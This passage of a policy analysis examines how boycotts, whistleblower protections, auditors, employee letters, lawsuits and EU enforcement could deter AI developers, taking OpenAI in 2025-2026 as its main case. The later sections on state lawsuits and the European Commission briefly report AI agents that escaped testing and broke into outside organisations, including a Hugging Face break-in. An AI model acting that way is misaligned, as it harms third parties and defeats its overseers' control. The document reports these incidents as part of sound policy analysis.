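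The largest gap is financial. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), two whistleblower lawyers point out that SB 53 does not explicitly let whistleblowers recover compensation for economic harm or distress. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would provide reinstatement, back pay and damages, and cover contractors. It was still a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch urged Congress to expand it in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). They recall that one OpenAI researcher risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. They also stress that retaliation is hard to prove when the employer gives another reason for a dismissal.

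Anonymity can also reduce R. If the developer has only a 10% chance of identifying the employee, her expected loss from retaliation falls from 90 to 9, as it would if the law removed nine-tenths of the loss. But it is hard to stay anonymous in a small team. An anonymous reporter also gets no public credit, which reduces v, and her colleagues can't take courage from her example if they don't know that one of them has spoken.

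Researchers who test a model from outside risk losing their accounts or being sued if their tests break the terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers commit not to sue or suspend people who do such research in good faith. This would reduce R for many potential monitors at little expense. But if a developer decides for itself what counts as good faith, it can withdraw the protection when a finding embarrasses it. The protection would be harder to withdraw if it were a legal right or if an independent reviewer judged good faith.

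### Paying for reports

A bounty increases v instead of reducing R. Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) programme, a whistleblower whose original information leads to sanctions above $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026).

The size of the penalty limits the bounty. SB 53 pays no bounties, but even 30% of its $1 million maximum penalty would be only $300,000. At that rate, a regulator would have to collect about $6.7 million to offset a whistleblower's loss of $2 million in shares, or twice that if the whistleblower thinks the case has an even chance of success. Awards also depend on politics. The SEC paid $60 million in its 2025 financial year, far less than in previous years, and Debevoise notes that the current administration has put less emphasis on awards.

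The US Justice Department's pilot scheme rewards people only for reporting misconduct that the department doesn't already know about, which encourages each witness to report before anyone else does. This helps when a single report can start an investigation, but it helps less when the authority needs several witnesses, because the second and third take the same risks for no reward. Dividing the award among everyone who provides useful evidence would suit those cases better.

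Bounties also attract false reports. In the earlier example based on Pei and Strulovici's model, a witness who had seen nothing accused the offender only if she had a grudge worth at least 0.4 to her. If a conviction also earned her a bounty of 0.3, and her chance of support from the other witness stayed the same, a grudge of 0.1 would be enough. The bounty would also make truthful witnesses more willing to report, but people with small grudges may far outnumber truthful witnesses who were hesitating. Paying only for evidence that investigators can check, such as test logs, removes much of this danger. The SEC still complains of frivolous claims, even though it pays bounties only after collecting a penalty.

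### One strong enforcer or many weak monitors

All these tools are meant to help a crowd act together. A society can instead give the job to a specialist, such as a regulator, whose sanction is large enough to deter by itself. This raises s enough to reduce the quorum to one, so the specialist doesn't have to wait for anyone else.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2018), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, compare two ways a group can discourage cheating, which are withdrawing cooperation and appointing an enforcer. In their model, people benefit one another by cooperating. Punishing is a burden on the enforcer, so she also needs a reason to do it. Her reason is that if she fails to punish a cheat, everyone else stops cooperating and she loses the benefits too.

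They find that a group is better off with an enforcer if it is large enough, its members care enough about the future, or her punishments are effective enough. Adding punishment by the crowd can make the total punishment weaker. Suppose that each of five people provides a benefit of 2 per round to each of the others and to the enforcer, and that ten rounds remain. The enforcer expects 100 from continued cooperation, so she will spend up to 100 to punish a cheat. If the other four also punish the cheat by refusing to cooperate for one round, the cheat loses 8, but so does the enforcer, who will then spend only 92.

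| Harm done by each unit the enforcer spends | Enforcer alone | Enforcer and crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 184 + 8 = 192 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 46 + 8 = 54 |

The crowd does better to leave punishment to an effective enforcer, but it should join in when the enforcer is weak. A boycott, for example, could reduce a regulator's capacity to act by shrinking the industry whose fees fund it. Most sanctions by AI monitors have no such effect, so they are less likely to hinder a regulator.

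Acemoglu and Wolitzky also argue that a specialist enforcer makes accidents less dangerous. If a whole community stops cooperating whenever it sees a breach, one mistake can start a collapse. With an enforcer, a collapse starts only if one person errs and the enforcer then errs too. If each errs 1% of the time, that sequence occurs once in 10,000 encounters, instead of about once in 100 for a single mistake.

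But in the model, the crowd still has to discipline the enforcer. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that in practice senior officials discipline junior ones, and the public disciplines those at the top. Citizens who want to punish a lax regulator then face the same coordination problem as monitors who want to punish a developer. Their threat is also weaker than in the model, since people who rely on AI at work are unlikely to give it up because a regulator ignored one violation. A developer facing a single enforcer also has only one party to win over. Hadfield and Weingast doubt that the rule of law can survive if only a state agency enforces it.

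It would be sensible for the regulator to impose the large sanctions while the other monitors supply evidence and watch the regulator. Watching the regulator is easier if it has to publish the complaints it receives and explain any decision not to act, since everyone can then see the same failure. The other monitors should also keep some sanctions of their own in case the regulator does nothing.

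### What US law lets monitors do together

Some forms of coordination are illegal, but the US Supreme Court ruled in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) that the Constitution protects nonviolent political boycotts. In 1966, Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants to win equal treatment. The merchants sued, and the state courts held the boycotters liable. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that only people responsible for violence could be liable for the losses it caused. The boycotters had also recorded the names of people who shopped at the stores and read them out at meetings. The Court held that this was protected speech, so a political boycott may use some of the social pressure that made guild members comply.

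Eight years later, in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Court ruled against a boycott by professionals. About 100 lawyers in Washington who defended poor people at public expense had refused new cases until the city raised their pay, which it soon did. The Court held that this was an illegal agreement among competitors to fix prices, however much their clients might gain from better-paid lawyers. Unlike the boycotters in Mississippi, who had wanted equal rights, the lawyers wanted more money for their own services.

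Users and campaigners who boycott a developer over safety resemble the boycotters in Mississippi. Auditors are in a weaker legal position because they compete with one another and sell their services to developers. If three audit firms jointly refuse to work for a developer until it pays more, they are doing what the Washington lawyers did. If they refuse until it restores its safety tests, their purpose is different, but they may also earn money from those tests, and a court might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an association of engineers, which had argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

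A conditional pledge would be especially risky for auditors, since it would be a written agreement among competitors not to deal with a customer. They are safer if an independent body publishes a standard and each firm decides alone whether a developer meets it. They can also jointly ask legislators for new rules. But if each firm must decide alone, none can give the others the promise a hesitant auditor most needs, that it will refuse too. Legislators could largely solve this by making certification a condition of releasing a model. A single auditor's refusal would then block the release without any agreement among auditors, unless the developer could find another firm willing to certify the model.

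## Applying the test to users, auditors, employees and critics

Even where the law lets monitors act together, whether they deter a developer depends on the harm each monitor can do to it (s), her cost of acting (c), the retaliation she risks (R), and how well she can see what the others are doing. The table gives rough estimates for OpenAI, the developer whose private monitors have left the most evidence.

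| Monitor | Harm that one can do | Cost of acting | Exposure to retaliation | View of what others do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | About $240 a year | A few minutes and a familiar tool | Almost none | A campaign's unverified totals |
| Auditor | Small, unless she publishes a serious finding | Months of skilled work | Loss of access and contracts | Other auditors' published reports |
| Employee | Small if she resigns, large if she reveals a secret | Strained relations at work | Dismissal, loss of shares | Good among close colleagues, poor elsewhere |
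| Critic | Small, unless she moves a court or a legislature | Staff time | Subpoenas and legal bills | Good, since critics publish |

### What a boycott could cost OpenAI

Early in 2026, activists started QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to cancel ChatGPT. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traces it to public records showing that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee. The campaign grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the agreement came hours after talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic broke down because Anthropic refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models.

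The boycott's organisers set out their demands in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose wrongdoing. They want OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political committees, and they want the company to refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They say the boycott will continue until somebody verifies that OpenAI has met these demands.

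Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people cancelled. TechRadar reported 17,000 signed pledges. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* gave both the organisers' figure of "tens of thousands" of sign-ups and the website's figure of 700,000 committed users. The campaign claimed 1.5 million by 2 March, but Farrant notes that this included people who had only shared a message on social media. In the Psst.org interview, the organisers said that 4.5 million people had joined through social media or the petition, and that the campaign had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations. Psst.org did not verify either number.

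If each of these people cancelled a $20-a-month subscription, OpenAI would lose at most $240 a year per person. The company finished November with revenue running at about $50 billion a year, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

| Subscriptions ended | Loss in a year | Share of OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (organisers' estimate of cancellations) | $48 million | 0.1% |
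| 700,000 (claimed pledges) | $168 million | 0.3% |
| 4.5 million (everyone who joined) | $1.08 billion | 2.2% |

If 700,000 users really cancelled, OpenAI would lose $168 million a year, which it takes in about every 29 hours. Forlini also reports that revenue was about 20% below the company's own expectations, partly because customers disliked its latest model. That shortfall is about $12.5 billion a year, roughly 74 times the loss from the cancellations.

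But a boycott only has to outweigh what the company gains from the conduct in question, not threaten the whole company. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the value of the Pentagon deal at up to $200 million. The deal was public, so d is 1, and s is $240 for a user who stays away for a year. The quorum is therefore about 833,000 users. If all 700,000 pledges were real, the boycott came fairly close, while 200,000 cancellations would be less than a quarter of what it needed. If the average boycotter came back after three months, the quorum would rise to 3.3 million.

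Even 833,000 is probably too low. A user who leaves also stops using OpenAI's computers, so the company loses less than her subscription fee. The contract may also be worth more than $200 million to OpenAI if it leads to further government work or goodwill in Washington. The donations are even harder to deter, since Brockman made them with his own money and bears only part of any loss to the company.

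An individual user has little reason to be afraid of cancelling. OpenAI won't sue her, and a supporter quoted in *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* says that switching takes ten seconds. But she might free ride on other people's boycott, because her $240 will never decide the outcome. Those who cancelled anyway presumably got something from it themselves, such as no longer paying a company they disapproved of, so they didn't need to know how many others would join.

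Institutions count for much more than individual users. The organisers say that one person at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking it to cancel a contract worth over a million dollars a year. If the university agreed, that would have the same effect as more than 4,000 individual users cancelling. Large customers are also becoming a bigger part of the business. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) reports that consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026, down from 75% in 2024. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes part of the later growth to products for businesses, so the share of revenue that individual users can withhold has probably kept falling.

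### Telling a boycott from ordinary turnover

A developer will respond to a boycott only if it notices one, which can be hard when so many people cancel their AI subscriptions anyway. Egan and colleagues studied card payments by 174 million US consumers up to April 2026. In that month, 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one of the four main AI services, and 2.4% paid OpenAI. Between 20% and 45% of subscribers were still paying after a year, depending on the provider. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026), reports that OpenAI, which did best of the four, kept 77% of new subscribers after one month and about 45% after a year, while Netflix and Spotify each kept nearly 70% for a year.

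The data company YipitData followed a different group, people who were already paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. In YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention*, 80.4% of those without a Claude subscription were still active at the end of June, after six months that included the height of the boycott. This retention rate is much higher than the Harvard figures suggest, probably because the group includes loyal long-term subscribers and YipitData can miss some cancellations.

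The YipitData rate gives a cautious estimate of normal turnover. Alberto, in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, counts about 35 million individual subscribers worldwide. If 19.6% of them leave every six months, about 38,000 leave on an average day. The 200,000 cancellations that QuitGPT claims would then equal five days of normal turnover, and 700,000 would equal 18 days.

Extra cancellations are easier to detect when they happen close together. Spread over six months, 200,000 of them would raise the total by 3%, and a rival's new model could easily have the same effect. If they all happened in one week, they would raise that week's cancellations by about 75%. A campaign that wants the developer to notice should therefore ask everybody to cancel on the same day.

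ChatGPT uninstalls jumped after the Pentagon deal. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports data from the market research firm Sensor Tower: US users removed the app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. The number of daily US users fell by 13% that day and by 5% the next, but it was then only 2% lower than in the previous week. Uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier, and 132% higher in April, according to Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). These percentages come without the underlying numbers, and some of the rise since 2025 must be because many more people now have the app. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and deleting the app doesn't by itself end a subscription.

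Claude's gains and ChatGPT's losses fit the boycott but also have other explanations. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* credits new products and viral marketing as well as the clash with the Pentagon. ChatGPT's share of the US market for AI apps had already fallen from 69% to 45% in the year before the boycott, according to Alberto. Of the people in YipitData's sample who paid for both services in December, about 25% were paying only for Claude by June and 5% only for ChatGPT. Some may have objected to the Pentagon deal, and others may have preferred Claude. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, quotes a lawyer who compares people with several AI subscriptions to a mechanic with several screwdrivers. Such people can drop a subscription for reasons other than protest.

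Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that card records don't show why customers left, so they can't settle the question alone. The Harvard data cover the weekend of the deal, so researchers could narrow it down by comparing ChatGPT cancellations in the days before and after with cancellations of Gemini, Google's chatbot, which was not part of the dispute. They could then check how many of those who left came back. A survey of people who cancelled that week would help identify their motives. OpenAI can ask departing subscribers why they are leaving, so it probably knows far better than its critics how well the boycott worked.

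Easy switching also weakens the boycott because OpenAI could replace users who leave over a principle with others attracted by a small discount. Egan and colleagues estimate that a 10% price rise would drive away 46% of paying users, according to the Chinese report. If that sensitivity works in both directions and holds worldwide, OpenAI could replace 700,000 lost subscribers by cutting its $20 price by nine cents, which would cost it less than $40 million a year, though rivals might cut their own prices in response.

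### Why OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract

OpenAI made some concessions. On 2 March, three days after the deal, Altman told employees that the company should not have rushed it out and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI and the Pentagon then added a clause against intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the clause covers personal data bought from commercial sellers, and intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement.

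This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer changing a decision under private pressure, but several kinds of pressure arrived on the same weekend. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* describes pressure from users who moved to Claude and from OpenAI employees who publicly questioned the deal. Cancellations could not have affected revenue much in three days, but executives could watch the uninstalls and one-star reviews come in. Altman wrote his apology for his staff and only later posted it publicly, which suggests he was at least as worried about them as about subscribers. He may also have wanted to stop Anthropic from presenting itself as the more principled company.

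The change may also have demanded little of OpenAI. The Pentagon had to agree to the clause and did so within days. The clause begins by referring to existing law, and its effect depends largely on what counts as intentional surveillance. The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's shifting explanations that week raised further doubts about how far the company would go to satisfy the government. OpenAI kept the contract, and the clause did not address the donations that had started the boycott. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reports that the organisers were still urging people to delete ChatGPT in June, by then with OpenAI's planned public share sale in mind.

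So the boycott probably helped change the terms of a deal that OpenAI had already made. It is much weaker evidence of deterrence, which would have required OpenAI to expect the reaction and decide not to sign. The episode could still deter OpenAI later, if remembering it leads Altman to consult his staff before the next such contract.

### Few auditors, chosen by the developer

The problem with auditors, unlike users, is that there are so few of them. Only a handful outside government have the skill and access to test a leading model in depth, and METR and Apollo Research are the best known. If a sanction needed the agreement of three out of five auditors, the developer could prevent it by winning over three.

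A developer can influence its auditors without bribing them. METR says that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Other testers charge the companies whose models they examine. Paid auditors want further contracts, and even unpaid ones can't work without access, so both have something to lose by offending the developer. Access can also come with conditions on publishing. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that the company's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, because readers could then take it into account.

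Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits closer to those of company accounts. Miles Brundage formerly advised OpenAI on policy and now runs a nonprofit that promotes independent audits. Outside experts would get secure access to confidential information, check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and judge its practices against a standard. The proposal defines four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited examination of a system to continuous verification of the developer's conduct, using methods that should work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for all developers of frontier models and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

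Deeper access would make violations more likely to be discovered. Published access levels would also help other monitors, since a customer or a journalist could see that a developer had allowed only a brief inspection. But the proposal will deter less if the developer can shop around for an auditor. Suppose each auditor would refuse to certify an unsafe model with probability 0.8, the auditors decide independently, and the developer can keep asking until one agrees.

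| Auditors whom the developer can ask | Chance that at least one certifies the unsafe model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

More auditors weaken deterrence here because the most lenient one decides the result. If someone other than the developer assigned one auditor at random, the chance of certification would stay at 20% however many auditors there were. If two assigned auditors both had to certify the model, it would fall to 4%. Requiring developers to disclose every auditor they approach would also help, since five refusals followed by one certificate would look suspicious.

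*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) suggests that such rules can make a large difference. It reports a field experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors then reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The reform changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of assigning auditors, and smoke is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model.

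A lenient rival auditor matters less now than it would if certificates were required, because a developer in the United States can release a model without one. If an auditor refuses to certify a model, the developer loses only the trust of people who were waiting for her opinion. A lenient auditor can restore some of that trust, but not much if customers know she is lenient. For now, auditors probably deter more by publishing what they find than by refusing to certify.

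### What employees have changed

Employees have had more effect on OpenAI than any other private monitors. In November 2023 the company's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. He was back within five days of his dismissal.

Conditions for signing were unusually good. Microsoft had offered to hire everyone, which removed most of the harm retaliation could do. Many employees also had a lot to gain from success, because they owned shares that could lose much of their value if the company fell apart. Each new signature was visible to colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed as well. Employees in that position will sign even if they see only a slight chance that enough others will. Microsoft and other investors also wanted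 Altman back, so the letter wasn't the only pressure. And the employees were defending their chief executive, so the case is weak evidence of how many would oppose him.

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also prohibited them from mentioning it, so a former employee who wanted to speak could not find out who else was bound. But one person who refused to sign was enough to expose it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing, was free to say publicly that he had turned the agreement down.

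Altman apologised the day after Piper's article. He said that the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents that bore his signature and allowed OpenAI to take back shares. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from their promise not to criticise it.

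Exposure is the most likely reason OpenAI dropped the agreements, since it had used them for years and dropped them within days of the article. Other things may have hastened the decision. Two leaders of its safety research had just resigned, one of them publicly criticizing the company, and current employees were learning that they would face the same terms. Lawyers may also have advised that a court would not enforce the agreements. OpenAI gave up less by dropping them than it would by abandoning a profitable release, because former employees' silence is of little use to a company that is known to have bought it.

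In a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked companies to stop using such agreements and to let employees raise concerns with the public when internal channels fail. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Former employees were much more willing to be identified, as one would expect if current employees feared losing their jobs.

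Larger letters have made it safer to sign. During the Pentagon dispute, employees of OpenAI and Google, almost 500 by Townhall's count, signed a joint letter called *We Will Not Be Divided*. They warned that the government was trying to split the companies by making each one fear that the other would give in, and that this could succeed only while employees didn't know where the others stood. The list of signatures addressed this by making their positions common knowledge. OpenAI made its deal anyway, but the letter may have contributed to the amendment a few days later, since Altman then knew how many of his own staff were likely to object.

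Signing a letter falls well short of imposing a sanction. Unlike the signatories of November 2023, none of these signatories committed to resign if OpenAI ignored them. Skilled AI researchers can easily find other work, so a conditional pledge to resign would be a serious threat if a few dozen people who were hard to replace signed it. The pledge would need some protection for employees who depend on the company for a visa or hold shares they can't yet sell. OpenAI's dismissal of the three researchers in October 2026 has probably made such a pledge harder to organise, whatever the reason for it.

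### Whether the subpoenas silenced critics

Critics harm a developer by persuading others to act against it, since they can't withhold money or labour themselves. How much harm they do therefore depends on legislators, judges and the press. OpenAI's subpoenas in 2025 are the best test so far of whether retaliation stops critics.

That October, NBC News reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas. OpenAI was defending itself against Musk's lawsuit over its conversion to a for-profit business. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were working with Musk. A company being sued may reasonably ask whether its opponent is secretly paying its critics.

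The recipients replied that the requests went far beyond Musk. OpenAI had asked Encode for its communications about SB 53, a bill unrelated to the lawsuit. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called the Midas Project, said that OpenAI wanted to know about every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. Such a list would be of some use in court, but much more useful to a developer trying to find out which of its employees were talking to outsiders.

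The groups continued to speak out. According to Calvin, Encode objected to the subpoena and handed over no documents. It kept campaigning for SB 53, which the governor signed in September. Calvin then described the subpoena in public. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, responded that it did not look good and that saying so might put his career at risk. His response was more embarrassing for the company than most things a critic could publish. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without the safeguards it had promised. OpenAI denied this.

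The subpoenas still harmed their recipients. Johnston said that insurers refused to cover the Midas Project because of the dispute. Without insurance, a group takes a greater risk with everything it publishes. In the model, this is a retaliation cost that continues long after the subpoenas stop.

These groups' response is also weak evidence that retaliation doesn't work, because they were among OpenAI's most determined critics before the subpoenas and more timid ones may have reacted differently. If a foundation decided not to fund a new watchdog, or a university lawyer advised a professor against signing a brief, nobody would have reported it. A better test would compare how many groups criticised OpenAI by name in the year before the subpoenas and the year after, and do the same for a developer that had sent none.

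In the earlier example of safety in numbers, if the developer could punish seven critics instead of three, criticising it would be a losing choice for each critic unless more than 70 took part. Few campaigns against a single company have that many organisations. QuitGPT's organisers, who had millions of supporters, told Psst.org that they had received no explicit threats from companies, although hackers had taken down their website three or four times. OpenAI can't subpoena millions of users, but a developer that wanted to stop the boycott would start with whoever runs the website.

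## Applying the test to regulators and legislators

OpenAI's lawyers can exhaust a nonprofit with three employees, but not the European Commission or the state of Iowa. Public bodies have permanent budgets, and their officials are paid to act on violations. Whether one public body can deter a developer alone depends on how large a sanction it can impose and whether its officials have their own reasons to impose it.

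### What each public body can impose

The European Commission has the strongest powers written specifically for AI. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that develop general-purpose models. It can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). OpenAI's revenue is about $50 billion a year, and 3% of that is about $1.5 billion. But the Act uses turnover from the preceding financial year, so the maximum fine for a company growing as fast as OpenAI is less than 3% of its current revenue. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026).

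American states have set much lower fines in their AI laws. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

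The table compares these fines with the $100 million gain from the earlier example and with the $12.5 billion OpenAI would gain if a violation raised its valuation by 1%. The chance of discovery is 50% in both cases.

| Sanction | Amount | Time OpenAI takes to earn it | Fines needed to offset $100 million | Fines needed to offset $12.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State fine for a first violation | $1 million | 11 minutes | 200 | 25,000 |
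| Largest EU fine | $1.5 billion | 11 days | 1 | 17 |

If all 50 states had a law like California's and each fined the developer once, its expected loss would be $25 million. A court could increase that loss by counting one omission as many violations. The largest EU fine would deter the $100 million violation even if the chance of discovery were 7%. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, and a tenth of it would not deter the violation even at a 50% chance of discovery.

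Losing access to the EU could cost OpenAI far more than a fine. If a fifth of its revenue came from there, a ban would cost it $10 billion a year. But a ban would also hurt European companies and users, so OpenAI may doubt that the Commission would impose one.

Illinois's audits raise the chance of discovery but not the penalty. Even if discovery were certain, it would take 100 state fines to offset a gain of $100 million. The audits may deter more by giving evidence to authorities that can impose larger penalties.

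### Nine states against one company

Some of the largest sanctions available to the states come from older consumer protection laws. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they allege ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety testing and cite the AI agents that hacked other companies.

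The states want court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT, as well as civil penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", and it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. The Associated Press points out that all the allegations may concern events before that release. It also reports that the watchdog Common Sense Media found some of the new protections don't work as intended. On the escaped agents, OpenAI says its review has found nothing close to the July incident. The company would prefer industry-wide policies, which would prevent its rivals from gaining while it alone made changes.

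The potential cost of the suits is uncertain. In August Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle nearly every state's claims over teenagers' use of social media. If the 42 states whose attorneys general sued Meta in 2023 had split that sum equally, each would have received about $430 million. At that rate, nine states would cost OpenAI $3.9 billion, or 28 days of revenue. This estimate is probably too high, since Meta is a much larger company. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the same legal approach won only $942 million from Meta, presumably because it counts different cases.

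Florida sued first, in June. Alabama issued a subpoena in August, British Columbia sued in September and the eight states sued in October. This sequence is consistent with each action making the next easier, but the July break-in and Meta's settlement also gave every attorney general new reasons to sue at about the same time. The eight states filed on the same day in what Xinhua calls a coordinated effort, so they were acting on a shared plan rather than following one another. Knowing when the eight states began investigating would help settle this, because Florida's suit can't have prompted an investigation that was already under way.

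Attorneys general have less reason to wait than most monitors. OpenAI can't fire them, and a state can win its case even if no other state sues. They also have little reason to free ride, because a state usually keeps the penalties it wins and an elected attorney general gets credit with voters. By the earlier test, an attorney general would join even if the others could succeed without her, so having more of them should make action easier, especially if they share evidence.

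Separate suits are also hard to defeat all at once. If each of the nine had a 30% chance of success and the courts decided independently, at least one state would win 96% of the time. But the cases rest on similar evidence, so a weakness in one could hurt them all. OpenAI could also offer some states a cheap settlement and leave the others to continue their suits.

Still, 41 states have not sued. All of the eight except Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and some Democrats may be reluctant to join what looks like the other party's campaign. Other states may be preparing their own cases or waiting to see how the first ones go.

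### The European Commission's slow start

The Commission didn't need any other monitor to act first, but it still moved slowly. In July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic later said its Claude models had gained access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that such requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

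On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that the investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

At least five months will therefore have passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the opening of a case, even though both companies had admitted what happened. A fine can still deter after such a delay. At the 20% discount rate used earlier, losing $1.5 billion two years from now is like losing about $1 billion today. But an investigation this slow can't stop a dangerous test in progress.

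The Commission may also lose in court. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but some lawyers doubt this. Suppose the Commission has a 40% chance of winning that argument and a 50% chance of discovering a violation. The expected loss from the largest fine is then $300 million instead of $750 million. That still exceeds a gain of $100 million, but the Commission would have to impose at least a third of the maximum fine to offset the gain.

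### Whether one legislator's defeat silenced the rest

Legislators can't avoid the waiting problem as easily, because a bill needs a majority and its sponsors have to win elections. Since August 2025 they have faced Leading the Future, a network of political committees that started with about $100 million. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife. The network wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

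Its main target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in 2026. Bores warned that the spending against him would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). The network replied that it supports regulation but thinks Congress should take the lead.

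Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, who lost the Democratic primary in June. His race is a test of whether a developer's allies can silence many people by punishing one. In the earlier model, a lobby could do this if everyone believed it would punish whoever spoke first.

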